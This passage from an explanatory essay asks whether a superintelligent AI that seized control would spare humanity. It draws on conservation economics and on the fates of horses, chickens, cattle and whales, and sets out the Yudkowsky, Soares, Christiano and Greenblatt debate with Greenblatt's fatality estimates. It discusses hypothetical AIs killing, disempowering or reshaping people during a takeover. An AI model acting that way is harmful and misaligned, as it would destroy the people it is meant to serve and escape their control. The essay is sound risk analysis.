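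In the earlier allocation model, an agent with a weak preference still spent a little on the weaker beings if that was enough to keep them alive. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) explains that Noah's best plan instead gives some species full protection, at most one species partial protection, and the others none.

This is partly because species share many of their genes. Suppose one species has a 99% chance of surviving and another has a 1% chance, and Noah can raise either by one point for the same money. Each has 100 genes of its own, and they share another 100. Helping either species saves one of its own genes on average. Making the first species certain to survive also secures the shared genes, which saves another 0.99 of a gene on average, while helping the second saves only another 0.01. Noah should therefore help the species that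 was already likely to survive, and a species gets no priority for being weaker or in more danger.

This result assumes that each extra point of survival costs the same. Courtois and colleagues note that the last few points cost more for threatened Australian birds, which could make it sensible to spread the money across species. They also show that the order of the list can change when species depend on each other. If a predator eats a certain prey, the cheapest way for Noah to save both may be to protect the prey, even if he prefers the predator. Perry and Shankar (2017) find that allowing for different possible futures also changes the list, in favor of species that hold ecosystems together. A dull species can therefore be safer than the formula suggests if a species Noah likes depends on it.

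Weitzman's approach has influenced conservation spending in New Zealand, but people don't usually choose which species to protect this way. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) describes the sand skink, a small Florida lizard that is losing its home to roads and buildings. Most of the attention and money seems to go to endangered animals that are large, furry or feathered, and the skink is none of these. So far, being popular has helped species get protection more than being unusual has.

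### Waiting to find out

In the search models, a company knows the odds, but in practice it often doesn't, and an extinct species can't be brought back if somebody later finds a use for it. This gives an owner a reason to wait. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of not destroying something now that may later prove worth having. In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed formally that an owner who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do something irreversible, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

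Suppose a man owns a wood and could turn it into a farm that would earn $20,000 this decade and $20,000 the next. The wood earns nothing now. In ten years he will find out whether it contains a valuable drug. There is a 25% chance that it does, in which case the wood will be worth $150,000, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. For simplicity, suppose he values later money the same as money now.

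If he clears the wood now, he gets $40,000. If he promises to keep it for both decades, he can expect 25% of $150,000, or $37,500. Clearing is the better of these two plans, but he can also wait ten years and then decide. If the drug is there, he gets $150,000, and if it isn't, he clears the wood and gets $20,000 from the second decade of farming. Waiting is worth $52,500 on average, so he should wait.

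This protects the wood for ten years. After that he has nothing more to learn by waiting, and three times out of four he clears it. He would clear it at once if he didn't expect to learn anything, if the farm earned more than $30,000 a decade, or if the chance of finding the drug were below about 15%. Option value is therefore a good argument against destroying something in a hurry, but it weakens as an agent learns more, and it has to outweigh the cost of upkeep in the meantime. An agent that discounted the future heavily would be less willing to wait.

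The argument also gives no special protection to individuals. The man needs to keep enough of the wood to find out what grows there, but he can fell any tree of a kind he has plenty of.

### Keeping the record and clearing the wood

Now suppose that for $5,000 the man can collect a sample of every plant, read its genes, store the results and then clear the wood. If the record is as good as the wood, he gets $40,000 from farming, pays $5,000, and keeps his 25% chance of $150,000. The plan is worth $72,500, much more than waiting. If the record could give him only half the benefit of the drug, the plan would be worth $53,750, still slightly more than keeping the wood.

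The history of medicines gives some support to this worry. Rausser and Small mention a project to synthesize a painkiller modeled on a toxin from a threatened poison dart frog in Ecuador. If it succeeds, the company will no longer need the frog as a source of the drug. They also note that the cancer drug taxol first came from the Pacific yew, but by 2000 came mainly from the Himalayan yew. People learned what to look for from the Pacific yew, then got most of their supply from a related species.

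A company can download a plant's genetic sequence without visiting the country where the plant grows, so whoever protects the forest may have nothing left to sell. Governments now treat this as a practical problem. In February 2025, countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, launched the Cali Fund, which is meant to support conservation, and invited companies that profit from such data to pay into it. But companies that pay do so because governments have asked them to, and they could keep using the data if the forest were gone.

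At present a genetic record is a poor substitute for many living things. Rausser and Small point out that a plant may make a defensive chemical only in its leaves, or only while insects are attacking it. Laboratories often test soil or leaf litter full of microbes without knowing which organism makes the useful chemical. A chemist may not be able to learn any of this from a list of genes. Stored seeds alone don't solve the problem either. Plant breeders have made little use of many gene banks, partly because nobody had recorded what each sample was good for.

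These gaps give an agent a reason to keep the species alive until it can fill them. A more capable agent could fill them sooner, by measuring more before it cleared the land or by predicting from the genes what the plant would do. If it could also regrow the species from a stored genome, clearing the wood would be reversible, and the agent would have much less reason to wait. It would need much more than genomes to preserve what is interesting about people, since a genome contains no language or memories.

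## Whether a very small preference would be enough

A being that is no longer useful or interesting may still take very few resources to keep. The hill farmer notices the two acres of grass her donkey eats because she owns little land. If she owned all of South America, even a slight fondness would be enough for her to let the donkey have them. Musk relied on this point when he said that getting rid of humanity would free material for very few extra robots. In the square-root model, an agent with many resources kept beings alive that an agent with few would let die.

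This is probably the best objection to the view that people are safe only until an agent finds a better use for the resources they live on. The objection is that even if a better use exists, the agent would not care enough about such a small gain to kill anyone for it.

Suppose sparing people requires an agent to give up a share c of everything it will ever have, and it is willing to give up as much as a share w. It spares them if w is larger than c. If c is one in a billion, a willingness to give up two in a billion is enough. But c may be much higher while the agent is still taking control than afterwards, and w depends on exactly what the agent likes about people. Much of the disagreement arises because writers are considering different parts of this comparison.

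### The price of a little sunlight

An advanced civilization might build a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all of its light. To keep life on Earth alive, the builders would have to leave a gap for the light that reaches us.

The size of the gap is easy to work out. Sunlight spreads evenly over an imaginary sphere with the Sun at its center and the Earth on its surface. If d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, the area of that sphere is 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is the Earth's radius. With a radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, the Earth's share of the light is

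πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The donkey's two acres would be about the same share of South America.

Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. He argues that it should not reassure anyone. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune comes to $77.18. He would hardly miss that amount, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. He could spend it on a cookie if he wanted to, but so could someone with far less money, so what he does with it depends far more on what he wants than on how rich he is. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them,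 and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

Soares had made a similar point in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI that cared nothing for living things could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in plants and animals, as long as burning the plants and animals yielded more energy than collecting them used. Soares roughly recalled that burning everything alive on a square meter yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. That would be a small gain, but the AI would have no reason to refuse it.

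The comparison with Arnault holds for an agent that doesn't care at all, but it doesn't show how likely such an agent is. A stranger who asks Arnault for $77 wants a gift, but people would be asking the AI not to kill them. Most of us would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of our wealth to avoid killing a stranger, which is less than a hundredth of a cent for someone with $100,000.

Yudkowsky would answer that we would pay because we care about strangers. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large for people to be spared. At 100 watts per body, everyone could live on 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

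Keeping people alive could take more than the Earth's share of sunlight if the agent wants the Sun for more than its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and that the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with its mass and energy. An agent that took the Sun apart to build computers would have to light the Earth some other way and stop it from drifting off. The two sides disagree about whether the agent would want to keep people alive, and whether people would live long enough to benefit. Even so, neither bases its case on the resources this would take once the agent has finished building.

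### A trace of concern

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He argued that because this gain is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed everyone, so Soares should have discussed whether an AI would have such a preference.

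A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on not killing people they mostly don't care about, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also expects an AI's preferences to form messily, as human ones did. There are many ways a messy mind could come to care a little about the civilization that created it.

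Christiano, commenting on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, said that people care slightly about what powerless creatures want, and not only about how cows look in a field. Soares understood the argument to be that humans, the only minds of this kind anyone has seen, ended up with some of this concern, so perhaps we should start by giving another such mind a 50% chance of having it. On this argument, peculiarities of human history might lower that chance to 10%, but hardly to one in a thousand.

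Christiano describes a concern for what existing people want, which is different from finding them useful, beautiful or interesting. An agent with a slight preference for looking at people could also spare the resources to keep them, but a few specimens or a good recording would satisfy that preference with fewer resources. Concern for what existing people want is harder to satisfy with a substitute, because those people want to go on living.

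Christiano didn't find this very comforting. He still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that everyone should try hard to prevent one.

### What the agent would want for us

Soares doubts that even humans have the preference Christiano describes. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He expects that if people met a young alien civilization, they would try to improve it instead of granting its wishes. An agent won't spend even a trillionth of its resources on one thing if it can spend that trillionth on something similar that it likes better.

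People who love nature might also change it if they could, for instance by removing parasites or stopping animals from suffering. An AI similarly fond of people might keep something like humanity but alter it to suit its taste, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

Soares and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book. They suppose that an AI has millions of small preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. That preference could mean many things, and the others would probably distort it. They offer three examples as illustrations, not predictions. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because these tiny worms are the most numerous. Or it might hold people to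 the values of the 2020s forever. They argue that an AI with some of our values is different from one that has all of them at a low weight, and that only the second would give us a small but good future.

Christiano answered that someone trying to help will normally try something else if they see that the creatures dislike the help. An AI could notice that people don't want to die without having a perfect theory of what they want. Soares replied that he was thinking of people who agree to each change and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. This is a real danger, but it comes after the AI has decided to keep people alive. Soares acknowledged that the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep and warp the people it found instead of killing them.

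Much of this disagreement is about what the preference is for. An agent has a reason to keep changing people if it wants them to be as good as possible by its own standards, but not if it wants to leave them alone. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming the ones already here, and it would do the same for octopus people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that an AI might care about us as much as we would care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't want to let die out.

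Such an AI would be like Joseph, who kept his old pear tree without claiming it was the loveliest he could have. But the AI would have to understand that leaving people alone includes leaving them sunlight and air.

The resources needed also depend on what the agent wants to preserve. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control, compares several ways of sparing people in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less than that, and storing and running copies of their brains might take only a trillionth. An agent willing to use one part in a hundred billion might therefore scan everyone's brain and let their bodies die. Some people would call that survival and others wouldn't,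 but a faint preference might not lead the agent to do anything better for them.

### The cost of waiting

An AI would probably have to give up the most to spare people while it was taking control. If it built factories as fast as it could, it might ruin the climate and kill people as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If the AI expected to use its resources for ten billion years, a month would be one part in 120 billion of that time.

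This assumes that the AI is patient. If it had a discount rate of 5% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything to come by about 0.4%, and a preference worth a billionth of that value would make no difference. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a small preference might fail. He adds that an impatient AI would usually have less reason to take over, since much of the reward might come too late, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

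An AI competing with others could also lose a lot from a short delay. Suppose two AIs control equally large industries that double every month, and each AI will eventually get a share of the universe proportional to the size of its industry. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and it gets a third of the universe instead of half. If both stopped, neither would lose much, but each would have to trust the other to do it. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

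A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to make sure they couldn't fight back. Soares thinks any AI would have such a reason, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them all. Christiano thinks this might matter to a weak AI but not to a very powerful one. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. So an AI slightly stronger than people may be more dangerous to them than a vastly stronger one that cares about them just as little.

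Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But a quick victory should make it easier for the AI to spare people. Christiano says that on views like Soares's, protecting the Earth would delay the AI by hours or days instead of a month. So this disagreement can't explain why Soares is more pessimistic than Christiano. Soares must be relying on his view that the AI won't care about people in a way that keeps them alive.

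In a later comment under the heading *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, Christiano explains that his 50% estimate includes AIs that care a bit about people. These AIs might fail to coordinate, or discover that keeping people alive takes more resources than expected. An AI might also have other preferences that conflict with human survival, or dislike people enough to want them dead. So billions of people could still die even if a small preference for keeping them alive were common among AIs.

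### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt considers only cases in which AIs that badly defy their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. In those cases, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He describes his estimates as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts drastically changing people without their consent as death, which would cover much of what Soares means by warping people.

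| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The takeover figures assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes in the 75% of cases in which humanity survives. Including the cases in which it goes extinct, the expected death toll is about half of all people.

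The figures for industrial expansion depend mostly on whether the AI has any reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks it is about 85% likely to have at least a small one. He first gives small motives a 20% chance of failing, then lowers this to about 15% because some AIs might care much more. This leaves roughly a 72% chance that the AI has a reason to spare people and acts on it. He adds a little to this for AIs that wouldn't want to expand quickly.

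One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the chance that the AI has a reason and acts on it to about 13%, and industrial expansion would then probably kill most people. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from a single guess about the AI's motives, so better estimates of the Sun's output wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

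The same reader gives an example of a preference that would be enough. Suppose an AI loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. So it would give up the Solar System to avoid killing them, but not most of the reachable universe. It would have no reason to give people more than they needed to stay alive. The reader thinks there is only about a 1% chance that training would produce such a preference.

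Greenblatt's 85% also includes AIs that don't care about people but expect somebody else, such as aliens they might meet later, to reward them for keeping people alive. The reader considers this the most likely reason, at 5–10%. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he would still say it had killed them. People would then have instrumental value again, as goods, and would be safe only if a buyer wanted them alive.

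Another problem, which Greenblatt raises, is that people and organizations rarely get around to satisfying their very small preferences. Somebody has to remember the goal and arrange the work, which can take more effort than the goal is worth. This weakens Christiano's comparison with humanity's $100 a year, because being willing to pay for something is different from organizing it. An AI already planning a vast industrial expansion might be better at acting on small preferences, and Greenblatt thinks it is plausible but unlikely that such an AI would never get around to sparing us.

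Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, likes some of Greenblatt's approach but expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He doubts that every dangerous AI would weigh the resources needed to keep people alive against the galaxies it could reach. For example, a surprising result in physics might upset an AI's understanding of the world so badly that it killed everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself. Such an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so took few resources.

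### Whether many values would secure a share

Christiano's case relies on AIs having messy preferences. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason to expect messy preferences in any intelligence that can cope with the real world. Living things evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad, such as pain, taste and fear, and don't combine them into a single score. A very hungry person eats without restraint, while someone less hungry remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen thinks competition between such concerns stops any one of them from being taken to extremes.

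He argues that an agent with one overriding goal would have to consider an impossible number of ways to reach it. Even a game of chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, by his count. But chess is an awkward example for him, because the chess program Stockfish has no goal except winning and beats people by examining a tiny fraction of those sequences. Yudkowsky uses Stockfish to show that a system can pursue a goal tenaciously without anything like human passions.

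Heylighen mainly argues that language models have no goals of their own and absorb human values from the text they're trained on, so they wouldn't consider feeding people into a paperclip factory. He doesn't claim that an agent with many values would give weaker beings a secure share of its resources. Still, it might seem that people would get some of those resources if their welfare were one of the agent's many goals.

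Whether people got what they needed would depend on how the agent settled conflicts between its goals. If it had 100 goals, one of which concerned people, and gave each a fixed 1% of its resources, people would get far more than they needed. If it instead chose whatever produced the most total value across its goals, as in the square-root model, the outcome would depend on the weight of the goal concerning people and the resources needed to keep them alive. If none of the 100 goals concerned people, having many wouldn't help. Yudkowsky points out that if just one of a hundred goals can always be served a little better with more energy, the agent has a reason to enclose the whole Sun.

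An agent might also let whichever concern was strongest at the moment decide, like the person on a diet. This is closest to what Heylighen describes, and it is dangerous for a weaker being. Suppose the agent has to decide 1,000 times whether to use the land people live on, and its concern for people is strongest 99.9% of the time. The chance that it is strongest every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A person who breaks a diet can resume it the next day, but the agent couldn't undo clearing the land by caring about people again. To be secure, people would need the agent to treat their survival as a fixed limit on how it pursued its other goals, or somebody else who could stop it.

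## What happened to animals kept for their usefulness

People have never treated the survival of their farm animals as a fixed limit on how they use land. They bred these animals for their usefulness, and in several cases that use later ended or changed.

Counts of animals are good evidence of whether a kind survived and when its numbers fell, but poor evidence of how the animals lived. It is also hard to tell from them whether owners kept animals for their usefulness or out of fondness, because a farmer who needs a horse's labor is often fond of the horse too. If fondness saved an animal that was no longer useful, a powerful agent without any fondness might not have saved it. Cases in which animals did badly even though people liked them therefore count for more than cases in which they did well.

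### The rise and fall of the American horse

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines didn't put horses out of work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, point out that the number of horses in the United States kept growing while railroads replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Trains carried goods only as far as the station, and horses and carts took them the rest of the way. Census takers counted 4.3 million horses and mules on American farms in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900.

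The number of horses on American farms peaked in the 1910s. Census results in the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) table *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* show 19.8 million horses in both 1910 and 1920, while mules increased from 4.2 to 5.4 million. Yearly estimates are somewhat higher. According to *Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item in Utah Digital Newspapers, farms had 21.4 million horses at the start of 1915, and the number then fell every year for 29 years. By late 1959, according to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, farms had fewer than 3 million horses and mules, 88% below the combined census total for 1920.

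Cars and trucks took over the work of horses in cities. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that about 1.8 million horses usually lived in cities, and that the Department of Agriculture was advising farmers to breed more mares because horse numbers were falling.

Few people expected tractors to replace farm horses altogether. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 sales booklet in which a tractor company assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. That year, the magazine Prairie Farmer suggested that tractors would do the heavy pulling and leave horses healthier and in better spirits. This was reasonable, because early tractors could pull a plow but were bad at weeding between rows of growing corn. As late as 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But manufacturers kept improving tractors, and the number on American farms rose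 from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites 1943 research from the South which found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Much of the cost of keeping a horse was the land needed to grow its feed. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to grow feed for horses and mules. A horse also eats every day, while a tractor burns fuel only when it runs. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year, but had to feed them all year.

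The number of horses on American farms fell at first mostly because farmers bred fewer of them, not because anyone decided to get rid of them. In April 1910, farms had 1.73 million horses born the year before. In April 1930 they had 495,000, a fall of 71%, although the total number of horses had fallen by only about a third. Many of the horses already alive probably worked for most of their natural lives.

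Later, slaughterhouses killed more of the horses and mules. By Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants killed about 3.4 million for animal food between 1940 and 1958, equal to about 30% of the fall in their numbers over those years. The share rose from 6% in 1940 to 49% in 1956. Most of the meat became food for pet dogs and cats.

Horse numbers have since partly recovered. The American Horse Council (2005), an industry group, estimated that the country had 9.2 million horses. Its later estimates, reported in Equus' *AHC releases results of 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study*, are 7.2 million in 2017 and 6.6 million in 2023. However, these estimates include horses at riding schools and private homes, which the farm census leaves out. The 2002 census found only 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*.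 On farms alone, the recovery since 1959 was modest.

Few horses today do traditional work. According to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), about 3% of Maryland's privately owned horses did such work in 2022, while 87% were for racing, competition or recreation. Thoroughbreds, which people breed mainly for racing, became more common while farm horses were disappearing. Owners registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s.

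Many riding horses probably have a better life than plow horses did. Maryland owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $10,000 a year in running costs on each recreational horse, though other owners spent under $1,700. But owners can lose interest in riding or run short of money. Across eleven American breeds, owners registered 55% fewer foals in 2022 than in 2001, a decline one foundation connects with the recession that began in 2007. Racehorses have little protection once they are too slow to win. In recent years, dealers have sent thousands of unwanted American horses a year to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico.

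### Using horses to predict what happens to people

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought the same might happen to human workers. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he wrote that people would become less important to production, just as horses did when tractors replaced them. He had already used horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to explain why rising productivity shouldn't reassure anyone. If tractors replace nine of the ten horses that bring in a farm's harvest, and the harvest stays the same size, the harvest per horse rises tenfold. But the last horse is no better at its work and may soon be replaced too.

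In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who point out that horses still exist. They say that a collapse in human numbers like the one horses suffered would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity. Horse numbers collapsed even though some farm work remained and people paid to ride and race horses. The surviving horses were still useful or had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to stay useful to a superintelligence, so they think we would survive only if it cared about us.

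This is right about why the remaining horses survived, but the comparison with humans is weaker on why the numbers fell. There were 25 million horses and mules in 1920 because farmers had bred them for work, and the numbers fell when farmers stopped. Machines didn't breed humans, who have children for their own reasons, so losing our usefulness wouldn't reduce our numbers in the same way unless we depended on wages that no longer paid for food. Otherwise, an agent that wanted our land would have to remove us from it, which is more drastic than not breeding a foal. Even a slight reluctance to kill might stop the agent from doing that, but a farmer with the same reluctance could still let his horses die out.

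Horses also owned no land and couldn't vote or learn a new trade. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add another difference they think Leontief missed, which is that humans are a deeply social species. But people's sociability, like the appeal of human athletes, keeps them in work only while their customers are also people and have money to spend.

In other ways, horses had it easier than people might. Humans have admired and ridden them for thousands of years, and although tractors and cars took over pulling and carrying, nobody has built an artificial horse for riders. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even fewer real horses would remain if people could buy an artificial one that was more fun to ride, more affectionate and cheaper to own.

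### Breeds that lost their work

Dogs as a species have never been in danger of dying out, but some breeds have. From the sixteenth century, cooks in large British kitchens put a small dog in a wheel on the wall. As the dog ran, the wheel turned a spit in front of the fire so that the meat cooked evenly. These dogs, called turnspits, had long bodies and short, crooked legs. Clockwork and other machines took over the job, and the breed had disappeared by about 1900. A museum in Abergavenny, Wales, has a stuffed turnspit called Whiskey.

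Other working dogs survived the loss of their jobs. Yorkshire terriers once caught rats in the mills of northern England and now live mostly as pets. People liked having them in the house, whereas Victorian writers who remembered the turnspit described it as ugly and unhappy-looking. Once the work was gone, having been useful did little to protect either breed, and its survival depended on whether people had another reason to keep it.

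Heavy draught horses, which people bred to pull plows and wagons, had less to offer as pets. The Suffolk Punch, a chestnut horse from eastern England, nearly disappeared, with only nine foals registered in 1966. Enthusiasts saved it, but it is still rare. The British government's *UK Farm Animal Genetic Resources (FAnGR) breed inventory results 2025 statistics release* reports that the number of breeding females in most native horse breeds stayed level or fell slightly between 2021 and 2025.

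The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Status and Trends of Animal Genetic Resources* (2024) counts 8,811 livestock breeds worldwide, of which 666 have died out and 2,323 are at risk. Horse breeds are especially threatened. Of the 386 living horse breeds whose status is known, 319 (83%) are at risk, and another 105 horse breeds have died out.

FAO's *Indicator 2.5.2* has the newest figures, which show that in 2025, among breeds of known status, 63% of those found in only one country were at risk, compared with 49% of those found in several. The true worldwide shares may be lower, because about half of single-country breeds have no recent counts, and the best data come from places where many breeds are at risk. In Europe, 83% of single-country breeds of known status are at risk, compared with 28.5% in Africa.

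FAO notes that the regions with the most breeds at risk also have the most specialized farming, which relies on a few highly productive breeds. Farmers need fewer breeds as they select more carefully for usefulness. A farmer who wants as much milk as possible, for example, has no reason to keep a cow that gives less, even if its breed was well suited to hill farming in the past.

People keep some breeds going for other reasons. Conservation programs, companies or research institutes maintain 374 of the breeds at risk, about one in six. For seven of the extinct breeds, people have stored enough genetic material that they might be able to recreate them. As with the plants in the wood, keeping a frozen record takes much less work than keeping a herd.

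### Chickens

Judged by numbers alone, no bird has gained more from being useful than the chicken. More than 25 billion are alive at any moment, over three for every person, and people slaughter more than 70 billion a year. According to an argument known as the "logic of the larder", chickens benefit from the demand for their meat because most of them would never have lived without it.

Researchers in Canada compared how fast chickens grew before and after decades of commercial breeding. They raised 180 chicks from each of three strains: one that breeders had left unchanged since 1957, one unchanged since 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. All the birds got the same modern feed, so differences in growth came almost entirely from breeding. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg on average and the 2005 birds about 4.2 kg. The 1957 strain needed 28 grams of feed for each gram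 of breast meat, and the 2005 strain needed 9.

Breeding made chickens much better at turning feed into meat, and chicken became cheap compared with other food. Americans ate about 9 kg of it per person in 1950 and 39 kg in 2005. The species became more secure, but only because newer strains replaced older ones. A strain from 1957 now survives as a research flock, useful mainly for measuring how much breeding has improved other chickens.

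The same thing happened to traditional breeds. Of the 608 living chicken breeds whose status FAO knows, 401, or about two-thirds, are at risk. Another 82 have died out. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, but their usefulness did little to protect most of the breeds people once kept.

Usefulness did even less for individual birds. A meat chicken usually dies at about six weeks old, though chickens can live for more than five years. Fast growth has led to weak legs and heart trouble. Farmers also ration the parent birds' feed, because their large appetites would otherwise make them too fat to breed well, so the parents are hungry for much of their lives.

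Before farmers had separate strains of chicken for meat and eggs, they fattened the young males from their laying flocks for months and ate them. Then breeders developed meat strains that grew much faster. These birds met the demand for chicken that had kept the laying-strain males alive, and a male from a laying strain was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Hatcheries now kill roughly seven billion male chicks a year by gassing or shredding them, usually within a day of hatching.

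Germany banned the killing of male chicks in 2022, after pressure from people who were upset by it. Many hatcheries there now test eggs and destroy the male ones before they hatch. The ban spared male chicks a violent death, but most are still not raised.

### Cattle and the aurochs

All cattle descend from the aurochs, a large, long-horned wild ox that once lived across Europe, Asia and North Africa. People began to domesticate it more than 10,000 years ago. Geneticists estimate that the humpless cattle of Europe and western Asia descend from about eighty wild cows. The aurochs is now extinct, while there are around one and a half billion cattle.

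Domestic cattle were one of the reasons the aurochs died out. Farmers cleared its forests and grazed their herds on what was left, and the herds probably passed on diseases. Hunters killed many of the rest. The last aurochs herd lived in the Jaktorów forest in Poland, where the king reserved the right to hunt them for himself and freed local villagers from some taxes in return for looking after the animals. A royal survey in 1564 found 38. The villagers' livestock kept grazing in the same forest, and the last aurochs, a cow, died there in 1627.

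If the aurochs and its descendants count as one lineage, that lineage benefited greatly from being useful, because people bred a few dozen captured animals into a population many millions of times larger. But someone who cared about the aurochs as a wild animal would say that people turned some aurochs into a different animal and gave it the land the others needed. This is a precedent for Soares's worry that an AI might keep something like humanity but alter it to suit its own taste.

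Yudkowsky and Soares observe on the If Anyone Builds It site that even farmers who know their cattle well don't let them choose their mates, because the herd's future profits depend on which animals breed. On most dairy farms, workers take a calf from its mother within days. A dairy cow could live for about twenty years, but farmers usually have her slaughtered at five or six, when her milk no longer pays for her feed. Beef cattle often spend part of their lives on pasture and die before they are two. Some of these animals have good lives for a while, but their usefulness gives the farmer a reason to provide only the comforts that pay for themselves.

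### Whales and their substitutes

People sometimes claim that petroleum saved the whales, because kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s on. This may seem plausible, since people didn't breed or feed whales, and whalers had no use for a live one.

But most of the killing came after kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the oceans*, estimate that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Engines and explosive harpoons let whalers catch the fast species that had escaped sailing ships. Chemists also learned to harden whale oil into a solid fat, which gave it a new use in margarine.

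Being rare didn't protect whales well either. Rocha and colleagues note that when one species became scarce, whalers moved on to another. But a ship already at sea hunting common whales can kill a rare one that surfaces nearby at little extra cost. This weakens the hope, which Clark's model gave some support, that the last few animals might be too expensive to hunt.

Legal protection was also unreliable. By Rocha and colleagues' figures, the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales and didn't report about 179,000 of them to the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling. International rules had protected right whales since the 1930s, but NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) puts the number of North Pacific right whales killed by Soviet whalers at 762, of which they reported only 11.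 In 2012, scientists at the agency estimated that only about 30 were left in the eastern North Pacific.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then, vegetable oils had largely replaced whale oil in margarine, and manufacturers had found other lubricants to replace sperm whale oil. Many countries had already given up whaling because there were too few whales left to pay for the ships. There was also a popular campaign to save the whales. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but a government whose whalers had already gone out of business had almost nothing to lose from a ban. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted whales commercially since then, though in much smaller numbers.

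No species of large whale died out in the twentieth century, and some populations have recovered quickly. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil have probably grown from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000. So substitutes eventually helped whales, but only after they had replaced whale products in nearly every important use and whalers had killed most of the animals.

### Who survived, and in what condition

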